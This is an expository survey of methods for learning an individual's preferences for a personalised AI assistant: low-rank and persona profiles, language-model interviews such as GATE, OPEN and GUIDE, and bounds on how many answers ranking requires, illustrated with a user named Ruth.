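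*PAL* (2024) represents each person by an ideal point, and options score higher the closer they are to it. The ideal point is a mixture of prototypes that the program learns from everyone's answers. Suppose the ideal is no contact with neighbours in one prototype and ten conversations a week in another. If Ruth is 70% the first and 30% the second, her ideal is three conversations a week, and a building with three suits her better than one with none or eight. A weighted sum of the number of conversations could not represent this, because more would always be better or always worse. But every ideal lies between the prototypes, so PAL could not represent someone who wanted 15 conversations. PAL also has a version that replaces distance with a weighted sum, and *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar score in its tests.

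Variational preference learning, developed by Poddar and colleagues, produces a posterior, a probability distribution over a person's possible profiles, instead of a single profile. An encoder network takes the person's choices as input and outputs an average and a spread for each number in the profile. A decoder network scores options for any profile drawn from the posterior. The spread shows which questions would be most informative. In simulated robot tasks, questions chosen this way worked as well as twice as many random ones.

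*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) replaces the profile's numbers with a list of 2,058 personas, each describing a real American based on their answers to more than 500 questions. Before a new user starts, GPT-5-mini estimates how likely each persona is to give each possible answer to each new question. The program then treats the user as one of the personas and works out which one.

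Suppose there are three equally likely personas, and their chances of giving Ruth's first answer are 60%, 30% and 10%. After she gives it, the personas' probabilities are also 60%, 30% and 10%. If their chances of saying yes to the next question are 80%, 50% and 20%, the program predicts that Ruth will say yes with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 65%.

This method can handle a new question before any real person has answered it, which standard adaptive testing cannot do. Wang and colleagues tested it on 17,692 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, using questions with four possible answers. They still used other respondents' answers to learn how common each persona was. After five questions, the method typically assigned a 36% probability to a person's real answer to an unasked question. This compares with 35% for the best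 form of adaptive testing and 25% for guessing, so the advantage was small.

| Design | What it assumes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Everyone is a mixture of a few basic sets of preferences | Positive weights that add up to 1 |
| PReF | Everyone weighs the same few dimensions, positively or negatively | Weights, and the next question to ask |
| PAL | Everyone has an ideal point somewhere between shared prototypes | An ideal point |
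| Variational preference learning | A few numbers can summarise a person's choices | A posterior over those numbers |
| Persona priors | Everyone answers like someone on a fixed list | A probability for each persona |

### Does the profile add anything?

Published comparisons differ on which design is best, and the shared model sometimes beats most of the alternatives. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM participants whose answers were not in its training data, giving it about four examples from each. It predicted 71% of their choices, compared with 61% for a shared model, 59% for PAL and 58% for variational preference learning. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated users, LoRe scored 93% for new users and the shared model scored 86%.

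*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) tested the same designs on PersonalLLM with a different setup. For new users with very diverse preferences, the paper's own method scored highest (95.1%), but the shared model (90.5%) beat PAL (89.3%), LoRe (88.6%), variational preference learning (86.9%) and PReF (81.1%). PReF had scored 94.4% for the people it was trained on, so it had learned their preferences but not dimensions that worked for others. In both papers, the paper's own method won, so an assistant's developer should test the designs on their own data and always include a shared model.

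Variational preference learning can also fail by treating all users alike, as a shared model does. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained it on simulated users with four types of preference. In every run, the encoder gave every user the same profile. The method predicted 57% of choices, the same as a shared model.

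This failure is called posterior collapse. To stop the encoder from memorising each person's answers, training penalises profiles that differ from a standard bell curve. If the decoder can predict most choices from the options alone, because most people prefer a well-written answer, it can learn to ignore the profile. The encoder then avoids the penalty by giving everyone the same profile.

Kim and Kim's research suggests a simple test for collapse. The assistant recalculates Ruth's profile as if she had chosen the other option every time. In a working model, the numbers in the profile change sign and their uncertainty stays about the same, whereas in a collapsed model the profile barely changes. Kim and Kim also trained the encoder to give opposite profiles to users with opposite answers, which prevented collapse in all their runs and raised accuracy with four types of user to about 62%.

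### VISTA: eight questions instead of 131

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) combines a latent profile with adaptive questioning and a rule for when to stop asking. The data came from 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, who had each answered about 130 of 226 questions on 15 topics, including religion, politics, trust and science. The researchers trained the system on 3,956 people, tuned it on 848 and tested it on the remaining 848.

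They first converted almost every question into a choice between two statements, such as "religion is important in my life" and "religion is not important in my life", splitting longer scales at the midpoint. This turns a survey into data that a Bradley-Terry model can use, but it discards the strength of each answer. On a ten-point scale, a 6 and a 10 become the same choice. If Ruth considers both family and work important, the converted answers do not show which matters more to her.

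An encoder based on variational preference learning, with Kim and Kim's remedy for collapse, turns a person's answers into a profile of 32 numbers. The program then adjusts the profile in 100 small steps to fit those answers better. A second network uses the profile to change the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3 8B, so that it answers more like that person. The language model's weights stay the same for everyone.

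VISTA scores each question by estimating how much each possible answer would reveal about the person's answers to other questions, then asks the one with the highest score. This differs from measuring information gain about the profile itself, because some of the profile's 32 numbers may hardly affect the answers that matter. VISTA stops when the highest remaining score is below a set fraction of the first question's score.

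| | World Values Survey | PrimeX |
|---|---|---|
| Questions available | 131 | 33 |
| Questions VISTA asked before stopping | 8.1 (6%) | about 8 (25%) |
| Share of the full gain that VISTA kept | 94% | 63% |
| Share that standard adaptive testing kept | 42% at most | 58% |

On the World Values Survey, asking a person one question provided 44% of the improvement in accuracy that came from using all of their recorded answers, and asking two provided 70%. Standard adaptive testing did much worse because it places everyone on a single scale, and attitudes to religion, immigration and science do not all fit on one.

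The gain in accuracy was small, however. With eight questions, VISTA kept 94% of the gain from the full set of answers, compared with 42% for the best version of adaptive testing. That difference amounted to only 1.65 percentage points of accuracy, which implies that the full set of answers improved accuracy by about 3 points.

The profile predicted answers better through its own decoder than through the language model. Given all of a person's recorded answers, the decoder predicted 78.9% of their other answers, compared with 72.7% with an average profile. On questions that divided people, the figures were 71.1% and 58.7%. The adjusted language model predicted 64.9% of all answers, compared with 62.3% with the person's answers in its prompt. An assistant that only needs to predict which option Ruth would choose should therefore use the decoder directly.

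Xu and colleagues used PrimeX to test whether a profile works in a new setting. This dataset contains 858 Americans' opinions on medicine, science and risk, and their beliefs about the world, such as whether it is dangerous. They did not retrain the encoder, which they had trained on the World Values Survey. From 18 answers about the world, the adjusted language model predicted 63.3% of people's opinions, compared with 60.9% when it used an average profile and 62.9% when the same answers were in its prompt. VISTA's lead over prompting was too small to be conclusive, as was its lead over adaptive testing in choosing questions.

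### When other people's answers mislead

A program can predict a person's answers with high accuracy by knowing only what people in general say. Suppose Ruth agrees with the majority on 90 out of 100 questions. A program that always predicts the majority's answer gets those 90 right and misses the ten where she differs, which make her profile distinctive. The assistant should compare its predictions with the most common answer to each question and with the predictions it would make from another person's profile. If the predictions from Ruth's profile are no more accurate than these, her profile contains nothing useful about her.

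On the World Values Survey, VISTA's adjusted language model failed the first test. It was 64.9% accurate, while always predicting the most common answer would have been 73% accurate. The profile's own decoder, at 78.9%, passed both tests. The language model was also much worse at predicting minority answers, getting 41% of them right on the World Values Survey and 24% on PrimeX, so it is least accurate for people with unusual opinions. These people also gain the most from a profile, which on PrimeX raised accuracy by 11 points on minority answers but lowered it by nearly 4 on majority answers.

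Predictions are also less reliable for people unlike those in the training data. A persona program must divide all the probability among the personas on its list, even if none resembles Ruth. After enough answers, it can become confident in the closest persona, even if the match is poor. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a fixed list of 20 questions led to slightly better predictions than asking all 86. Making the personas' answers nearly certain worsened predictions more, because the program settled on one persona too early. Its predictions were then often worse than giving each answer a 25% chance. Wang and colleagues also warn that a language model may rely on stereotypes for groups with few personas on the list.

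In any of these designs, it is a warning sign if predictions stop improving, or get worse, as Ruth answers more questions. The assistant can check for this by setting aside a few of her answers and predicting them after every five new ones. If people like her are missing from the data, the assistant needs to collect answers from some people like her or rely more on her own.

Some people have preferences that nobody else shares. Suppose Ruth gives to a small hospice every December because her father died there. A low-rank model might correctly predict that she prefers health charities to museums, but it would rank this hospice below larger ones that do the same work. Adding more people or dimensions to the model would not help, since nobody else's answers depend on where her father died.

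The assistant can allow for such exceptions by adding a personal term to the formula:

u_i(x) = Σ_k w_ik r_k(x) + e_i(x)

The term e_i(x) starts at zero and changes only when Ruth's own answers about an option repeatedly differ from the prediction. Other people's answers cannot fill it in, so the assistant has to learn about the hospice from Ruth. Tests of digital twins, which are language models that answer in a real person's place, give some idea of how much of a person's preferences belongs in this term.

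## Interviewing with language models

Ruth's assistant could ask her hundreds of prepared questions about charities and never learn about the hospice where her father died, because nobody writing the questions would have thought of it. If it asked how she decides where to give, she would probably mention the hospice in her first answer. A language model can interview her this way, asking questions in ordinary words and choosing each follow-up based on her answers. It can later use the transcript to predict her choices.

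A person who answers in words can explain the reason for a preference, which helps the assistant judge where else the preference applies. She can also add conditions, such as giving less in a year when her mother needs help, and bring up values that the designer never listed.

### What people ask for in their own words

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an AI system as part of the PRISM survey. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Most asked only for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, others wanted reliable sources or the expert consensus, and others wanted the truth even if it was unpopular. An AI that always gave the expert consensus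 would suit people who trust experts but annoy those who think experts avoid awkward facts. *PRISM-X* (2026) grouped free-text preferences and also ended up with separate groups for not lying, stating true facts and admitting uncertainty.

Many people also distinguished what the AI should do by default from what it should do if requested. One wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A choice between a formal answer and a chatty one cannot express that rule. If this person picked the formal answer nine times out of ten, a Bradley-Terry model would treat the tenth choice as noise, even though she had asked for a chat that time.

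The instructions averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first. Two researchers who coded the same sample agreed only moderately about which values it contained (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The survey also invited people to describe different behaviour for different contexts, which probably made conditions more common.

### Five minutes of questions

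In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model reads the conversation so far and writes a question meant to be as informative as possible. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tested GATE with GPT-4 on three topics: which online articles a person would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Depending on the interview, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for the person to judge. Comparison groups wrote a description of their preferences or, for articles only, labelled real examples.

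Each of the 388 participants had five minutes to express their preferences. They then answered yes or no about 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 email addresses, and GPT-4 used what they had said earlier to estimate the probability of each yes. Li and colleagues scored each method by the probability it gave to people's actual answers, and gave more credit to methods that improved quickly.

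Open-ended questions did better than the comparison methods for articles and email addresses, and about as well as written descriptions for the bread. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description. Much of the advantage was in speed, since the differences after five minutes were not always significant. For email addresses, only the interviews with invented examples did significantly better than guessing with no information about the person.

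The interviewer's instructions are simple enough to copy. For articles, GPT-4's instructions were to aim for breadth over depth and never to assume that an answer was complete. Ruth's assistant could add a list of her five domains so that it does not spend the whole interview on one.

### Helping people work out what they mean

Sometimes a person has to see a few cases before she can say what she wants. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system for this called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. They tested it in the apple-picking and self-driving-car studies that also compared pooled and individual networks. For the apple-picking game, the interview went as follows:

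1. The program sorts over 1,000 recordings of the game into groups and shows the person one from each group. She says whether the character behaved respectfully and explains why in one to three sentences.
2. GPT-4 Turbo guesses which features she relied on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard. It also suggests others, such as whether it picked up garbage.
3. She corrects the guess and can judge the first recordings again.
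4. The program finds a recording it is unsure about, meaning that it gives "respectful" and "not respectful" similar probabilities, and asks her about that one.
5. The language model judges new recordings using everything she has said.

The 21 participants used 12 different features between them, and only two used the same set. Some features depended on the order of events, such as whether the character entered an orchard while its owner was away, which a designer could easily have left off a list of attributes.

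With the full interview, the model predicted 68% of judgements of respect, compared with 59% when it had only people's first explanations. For the nine people in the self-driving-car study, the figures were 65% and 53%. Blair and colleagues attribute the improvement to reflection, but the full interview also gave the model more answers.

A small network did better than the interview on self-driving cars, reaching 79% after learning from 30 of a person's own choices and a list of each scenario's features. At the speed people worked, 30 choices took about seven minutes, while the interview took 18. On respect, 30 choices gave only 59%. Interviews therefore seem most useful when nobody knows in advance which features matter. If the assistant already has a good list of features, it can probably learn more per minute from choices.

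### Getting past slogans

People who are asked about their values often reply with a slogan or a rule. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an interview designed to find the values behind these answers. The interview is the first stage of Moral Graph Elicitation, a method for combining many people's values.

GPT-4 starts by asking what the person pays attention to when making a particular kind of choice. If she gives a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. If she is stuck, it can ask about a time when she lived by the value, or about someone she admires and what that person would notice. It then drops purely practical requirements. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open, but she values being able to talk intimately there.

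The result is a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of what she looks for. She can edit the card until she is satisfied. Two people who both value honesty can get different cards, because one watches for weak evidence and the other for ways the listener could misunderstand. Ruth's card might be titled "Company at the end" and list whether someone sits with patients at night and whether families can stay. Her assistant could then look for the same things when she asks about volunteering or care for her mother.

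Of 500 Americans who tried the process on questions such as how to advise a girl considering an abortion, 97% ended up with a card. Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented. These figures measure satisfaction, and people may be satisfied with a card that predicts their choices poorly.

### Letting the person edit the model

A choice model stores preferences as numbers, which Ruth could not check even if she saw them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) translates the numbers into statements that a person can correct. A language model first writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses these reasons into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or suspense for films. The program then finds the direction in its numerical representation of the options that corresponds to each name.

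In two experiments, 450 people judged dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. After every choice, some participants saw what the program had inferred about the three dimensions on which the two options differed most. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-point scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program then looked for weights that made the person's choices likely and stayed close to these corrections.

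| Change to the model | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding corrections by keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding corrections on the five-point scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on choices the model had not seen. Naming the dimensions helped most, even for people who never saw the names. Corrections were most useful after the first few choices and less useful as choices accumulated, which suits an assistant with a new user. If it infers from one donation that Ruth likes small charities, she can immediately tell it that size didn't affect her choice.

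### Language for the questions, probabilities for the score

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* presents OPEN, a system that uses a probability model to record how much each thing matters to a person as a set of weights. A language model that both asks the questions and predicts the choices has no such explicit record. In OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article is about science, and ranks them to provide starting probabilities for the weights. OPEN picks the pair of feature combinations with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns the pair into a question with a sample article for each side. OPEN updates the weights after each answer, then uses them to predict choices between real articles.

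About 40 people tried each version of the system. Given the same questions and answers, the probability model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. It also did better than the participants' own rankings of the ten features, which fits the earlier finding that people struggle to state weights directly. But GPT-4 predicted choices much better after open-ended questions than after pairwise ones. The open-ended answers evidently contained information that OPEN could not use, because it accepts only choices.

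*GUIDE* (September 2026) can use both. Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues designed it for any set of options with measured features and tested it on investment portfolios. Suppose Ruth uses it for her savings.

**Preparation.** GUIDE starts with a catalogue of portfolios and a survey of investors. It looks for groups whose answers differ from the average, such as older people who plan over shorter periods. A developer can accept, edit or drop each pattern it finds.

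**Discovering dimensions.** Ruth describes what she wants, and a language model proposes dimensions such as low risk or low fees. GUIDE accepts a dimension only if it corresponds to measured features, adds something new and is internally consistent. If Ruth wants to avoid tobacco companies, for example, the catalogue has to record which portfolios hold them. This phase lasts at least two turns. GUIDE uses the survey patterns only after this phase, so that they don't steer the conversation towards what the average investor wants.

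To calibrate Ruth's weights, GUIDE represents their possible values as 200 particles. It can ask her to choose between two portfolios, to say which of two dimensions matters more, or to confirm a possible rule. It picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about how she would rank the portfolios, after adjustments that keep one type of question from being chosen too often. The language model puts only the chosen question into words. If Ruth later mentions something new, GUIDE can return to discovery.

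**Turning free text into evidence.** Suppose Ruth says she couldn't sleep if her savings fell by a third. The language model scores the remark on every dimension, here strongly positive for low risk and zero for low fees. GUIDE then raises the probability of particles that give low risk a large weight, but limits how much any one remark can change the probabilities. The table shows a simplified version with three particles, in which the remark doubles the probability of the particle with the highest weight on low risk and halves that of the particle with the lowest. Ruth then chooses the safer of two portfolios. The probability of that choice was 40%, 50% and 60% under the three particles.

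| Weight on low risk | At the start | After her remark | After her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 14% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 29% | 26% |
| 3 | 33% | 57% | 63% |

**Hard and soft rules.** If Ruth says she will never hold a portfolio above a certain level of risk, GUIDE treats this as a hard rule and removes such portfolios from its recommendations, however well they score. A soft rule only makes some particles less likely. GUIDE lowers a particle's log probability by 2 × its confidence in the rule × the size of the violation. With a confidence of 0.8 and a violation of 0.5, the log probability falls by 0.8, which multiplies the probability by 0.45 before rescaling. If Ruth's choices keep breaking a hard rule, GUIDE demotes it.

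**Stopping.** Once its ranking of the portfolios has been stable for several turns, GUIDE asks a few questions chosen to overturn its recommendation. If the answers do overturn it, GUIDE goes back to calibration. Otherwise, it stops.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE only on simulated investors. Claude Sonnet 5 played five characters, from an aggressive young investor to a cautious retiree, each with hidden weights. The table gives average regret (lower is better) over 50 runs with 75 portfolios to choose from. PEBOL is an earlier hybrid that asks yes-or-no questions.

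| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE with pairwise questions only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

The full version was slightly ahead at turn 5, but by turn 15 its regret had doubled and was three times that of the pairwise version. Tiwari and colleagues think that asking a less-used type of question late disturbed estimates that were already good. An assistant could therefore mix question types at first and ask only pairwise questions later.

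GUIDE's lead over OPEN and PEBOL is harder to interpret because GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the other two ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The simulated investors also added up weighted features, much as GUIDE assumes people do. Real investors may be vaguer and less consistent, and may want things that no weighted sum can represent.

### How interviews go wrong

An interviewer can change the views it is trying to learn. In interviews after the apple-picking study, several people told Blair and colleagues that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. They may have reflected usefully on the suggestions or simply adopted them. Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with people who had only written a description. Similar proportions of each group said yes to each test question. This suggests that the interviews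 did not shift answers much on average, but the comparison would miss shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out.

To check whether its questions were leading, the assistant can have Ruth make a few choices before the interview and similar ones afterwards. If it has suggested that she might care about charities' overheads, it can later ask her to choose between two charities that differ in overheads and results, without pointing out either difference. If she talks about overheads but never bases her choices on them, she probably got the idea from the assistant.

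A language model can also invent preferences by filling gaps with what people typically want. One participant in the OPEN study complained that the chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". The evidence for this problem comes more from complaints than from measurements. The assistant can guard against it by attaching Ruth's own words to every statement in her profile and deleting any statement that has none. It can also remove an answer from the transcript and write the profile again. If the preference that the answer supported still appears, the model may have supplied it.

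A transcript doesn't show how confident the model should be in its predictions. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for yes-or-no predictions, it sometimes gave the same answer for every test case, so they asked for probabilities instead. Probabilities can be wrong too, so the assistant can check them against Ruth's later answers. It can also compare its confidence on topics she has discussed with its confidence on topics she hasn't. If it is equally confident about both, its confidence doesn't come from her answers.

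Li and colleagues gave up on free conversation because GPT-4 repeated itself and got sidetracked by the latest reply. Restricting it to one type of question reduced the problem, but participants in the OPEN study still complained of repeated questions. Both studies used GPT-4, and newer models may do better. The assistant can count how many questions it has asked about each domain. It can also delete a passing remark, or move it earlier in the transcript, and see whether its predictions about unrelated choices change. For example, Ruth's joke about her neighbour's dog should not affect which pension fund it recommends.

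The hardest failure for Ruth to notice is her own agreement with a convincing summary. In the experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, film-goers could keep or remove inferences. They clearly preferred the summary that used their corrections, although the corrections had not made predictions more accurate. Both summaries had the same format, so people may have liked seeing their own corrections repeated. The comparison between preference and accuracy is inexact because the researchers chose the settings for the accuracy test after the experiment. In the OPEN study, people who had answered pairwise questions written by GPT-4 thought the questions had covered their preferences well, but lowered their ratings after seeing the test articles.

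Asking Ruth whether her profile sounds right is therefore a weak test. The assistant can make it stronger by showing her two profiles, one of them someone else's, and asking which is hers. It can also tell her that one statement is false and ask her to find it. If she can't, her approval is weak evidence that the rest is accurate.

### One topic at a time

Each of these interviews covered a single topic, and most took five to 18 minutes. Researchers have also built agents from two-hour interviews about a person's whole life, but two hours would allow about seven seconds for each of a thousand values. At 15 minutes per values card, a thousand cards would take 250 hours.

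An interview can cover more domains if the assistant asks about reasons that apply in many of them. If Ruth says she wants a permanent contract because her family once had to leave their home, the assistant can guess that she will also want a long lease. But the same reason could make her keep cash for emergencies or put every spare dollar towards a house, and the assistant would have to ask which. Each new dimension that comes up in conversation also needs a weight, and the assistant needs more answers to estimate it.

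## How many answers many dimensions require

A simple count shows the fewest answers that Ruth's assistant needs to rank a list of items, whichever method it uses.

### The cost of a full ranking

The argument that 20 values need at least 62 comparisons works for a list of any length. A list of n items has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and each answer at best halves the number that remain, so finding the right order takes at least log₂(n!) answers. This minimum applies to every kind of yes-or-no question, not just comparisons.

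Mistakes increase the number of answers needed. If 10% of Ruth's answers are wrong, each answer carries 1 bit minus the entropy of a 10% chance, or 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The assistant then needs at least 1.88 times as many answers as it would if they were all correct. At nine seconds an answer, Ruth can give 400 an hour.

| Items | Minimum answers if all are correct | Approximate minimum if 10% are wrong | Time if 10% are wrong |
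|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62 | 115 | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 525 | 990 | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 2,042 | 3,840 | 9.6 hours |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 16,100 | 40 hours |

Real methods need more than this. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* proves that sorting a long list of n items at this error rate takes about 2.28 × n log₂ n answers. Of the 2.28, 1.88 is for finding each item's place, and the rest is for making sure that neighbours are in the right order. For 1,000 items, the formula gives about 22,700 answers, or 57 hours. The formula assumes that asking a question again produces an independent answer. If Ruth would only repeat her first answer, mistakes included, no method can reliably get the whole order right.

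Questions with more possible answers can provide more information. A best-worst choice among five values has 20 possible answers, so it provides up to log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits. But it takes longer, and it provides more information per second than yes-or-no questions only if Ruth finishes it within about 39 seconds.

Even 400 answers may be more than most people will give. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare possible results of a system for allocating donor hearts. The 26 people who finished answered 40 questions on average, and none answered more than 74. Those who gave up stopped after about eight questions.

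### Weights and interactions

An assistant that scores items by their attributes only has to learn the weights, so the number of answers it needs doesn't depend on the length of the list. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) learns an additive model one weight at a time, designing each comparison to halve the range in which a weight could lie. For six weights and an overall error of at most 0.05, this takes about 25 comparisons if every answer is free of errors. For 100 weights it takes about 800, or two hours, and each weight could still be off by 0.005, which is half the average weight. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons has to grow at least in proportion to the number of weights.

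The program has to choose the comparisons itself. Ge and colleagues also considered a program that learns from pairs it is given. If the answers contain no errors, it can learn to predict answers about more pairs of the same kind. But it may never find the weights, for example if one option in every pair is better in every way.

Additive models can predict people's choices fairly well. Zilberstein and colleagues described each result of the heart system by six attributes, such as the years of life gained and the distance the hearts travel. The weights they fitted to a person's answers predicted 76% of that person's answers to ten new questions, or 80% without the pairs that people called too close to judge. Thirteen participants also explained their choices. Language models given both the explanations and the answers predicted at most 79% of this group's new answers, compared with 82% for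 the weights.

But an additive model leaves out interactions, such as a short commute mattering less to someone who works from home. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of attributes.

| Model of 100 yes-or-no attributes | Unknown numbers |
|---|---|
| Additive | 100 |
| With all 4,950 two-way interactions | 5,050 |
| With all 161,700 three-way interactions as well | 166,750 |
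| Unrestricted | 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if we assume only that more of a good thing is never worse, finding the option with the highest total utility for two people can still take a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

The assistant can instead add interactions between attributes only when it can't explain Ruth's answers without them. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) finds the models that explain all the answers with the smallest groups of interacting attributes, then picks the one with the fewest groups. If separate scores for each attribute fit Ruth's answers about jobs, the assistant uses those. If not, it tries pairs of attributes, then groups of three. But it will miss an interaction between two attributes if none of the questions revealed it.

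A CP-net, which records the direction of each preference but not its strength, takes fewer answers to learn if few attributes depend on others. In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) calculated a standard measure of how much data such a network takes to learn. For n yes-or-no attributes, the measure is 2^n − 1 if an attribute can depend on any number of others, but only about n × 2^k if each depends on at most k others. When each attribute depends on at most one other, their program needs at most 2n + e log₂ n answers, where e is the number of dependencies. For 100 attributes with ten dependencies, that is about 270 answers.

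Those answers cover only pairs of options that differ in a single attribute. *CP-nets* (2011) shows that finding a person's favourite option from such a network is easy, but working out which of two very different options she prefers is computationally hard in general.

### If only a few attributes matter

Attributes that a person barely cares about take the most questions to learn. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) shows that even finding out whether the person wants more or less of such an attribute takes more questions. The assistant can avoid most of these questions by assuming sparsity, which means that many attributes have zero weight.

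Suppose only s of the d attributes matter to Ruth, and the assistant doesn't know which ones. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, proved that the number of answers needed for a given accuracy is then proportional to s log(d/s) instead of d. With five relevant attributes out of 100, s log(d/s) is 5 × ln 20, or about 15. With five out of 1,000, it is about 26. To get the number of answers, each figure has to be multiplied by a constant that depends on the accuracy and the noise. For the same accuracy and noise, ten times as many attributes would therefore require less than twice as many answers.

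Because searching every possible set of relevant attributes would take too long, Yao and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which sets weights that barely improve the fit to exactly zero. This does nearly as well as the best possible method, provided no attribute is close to being a copy or mixture of others. In one test on choices between AI answers, the penalty kept fewer than 8% of 2,048 features and raised accuracy by at least 3 percentage points.

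*High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (Liao, Lall and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks directly for the relevant attributes. Suppose apartments have 100 attributes. The program divides these into 15 blocks of up to seven. For each block, it shows Ruth two apartments and lists only the attributes in that block. She picks one apartment or says that none of the attributes matters to her, in which case the program drops the block. If three attributes matter to her, at most three blocks remain, so 15 questions cut the list from 100 attributes to at most 21.

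The program then tests smaller groups. If Ruth picks between two apartments based on rent, floor area, ceiling height and the age of the kitchen, at least one of those matters to her. The program next shows her only ceiling height and the age of the kitchen. If she says neither matters, then rent or floor area must, so the program asks about rent alone. Finding all three relevant attributes takes at most 17 questions after the first 15.

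In simulations with 100 attributes, finding a person's favourite option took 29 to 42 questions, depending on how many attributes mattered. An earlier method that did not assume sparsity (that only a few attributes matter) took about 1,100. Liao and colleagues also asked 30 people which attributes they considered when comparing cars, houses and basketball players. The lists had 33 to 104 attributes, and over 80% of participants considered five or fewer. The sparsity assumption therefore seems reasonable for a single kind of decision, though people may not notice everything that influences them.

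Assuming sparsity is risky because the assistant stops asking about any attribute whose weight it has set to zero. Liao and colleagues' program assumes error-free answers, so one careless "none of these matters" permanently removes up to seven attributes. The program could also remove the elevator, which Ruth needs only on higher floors, if the floor was in a different block. Dropping attributes that matter only slightly is also risky, because twenty of them can together outweigh one that matters a lot.

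The relevant attributes also differ between kinds of decision. If Ruth considers five attributes in each of 100 kinds of decision and no attribute recurs, the assistant must still learn 500 weights.

### If a few dimensions describe every item

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that every item has a known position on a d-dimensional map, and that people rank items by each item's distance from an ideal point. Low-rank models learned from other people's answers can provide such a map.

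The map makes most orders impossible. If charities lie on a line from local to global, nobody can rank the most local one first, the most global one second and one from the middle last. For n items on a d-dimensional map, the number of possible orders grows like n^(2d), far more slowly than n!. With 300 items and three dimensions, there are about 1.5 × 10^13 possible orders, so the minimum number of answers is 44, compared with 2,042 without the map. With 1,000 items and three dimensions, the minimum is 55.

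To get close to this minimum, the program adds the items in random order and asks about a pair only if earlier answers leave the result open. Each answer shows which of two items is nearer to Ruth's ideal point, and so which side of the boundary midway between them contains the point. As the region that could contain the point shrinks, fewer of these boundaries cross it, and the program can infer the answer for any pair whose boundary doesn't. If every possible order is equally likely, the average number of questions is at most a constant multiple of d log n. In simulations with 100 items, it never exceeded twice the minimum. If the program picked pairs at random, it would have to ask about nearly every pair.

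Real judgements fit a map less well. Jamieson and Nowak tested a version of the program that tolerates errors on people's judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. A person who gets a comparison wrong may get it wrong again, so instead of repeating the question, this version compares both items with up to 15 others and takes a vote. With a three-dimensional map, it asked about 18.5% of the pairs, or roughly 900 questions, more than the 525 that an error-free sort of 100 items could take. It still put 29% of the pairs in the wrong order. The map itself disagreed with 21% of the judgements, partly because the judgements were noisy.

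Like the low-rank models, a map misses exceptions such as Ruth's hospice. The assistant can find out how much the map misses only by predicting the answers to new questions and then asking them.

### If values form a tree

The assistant can also divide a long list into branches. Suppose 300 items fall into five domains, each with six groups of ten. Ranking the domains, the groups within each domain and the items within each group takes at least 709 error-free answers, compared with 2,042 for ranking all 300 items together.

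Those rankings don't show how an item in one group compares with an item in another. To compare them, the assistant needs weights, and it has to assume that an item's overall weight is its share of the group, times the group's share of the domain, times the domain's share of the total. If Ruth gives health 30% of the total, pain relief half of that, and sleeping through the night a fifth of pain relief, then sleeping through the night gets 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3% of the total.

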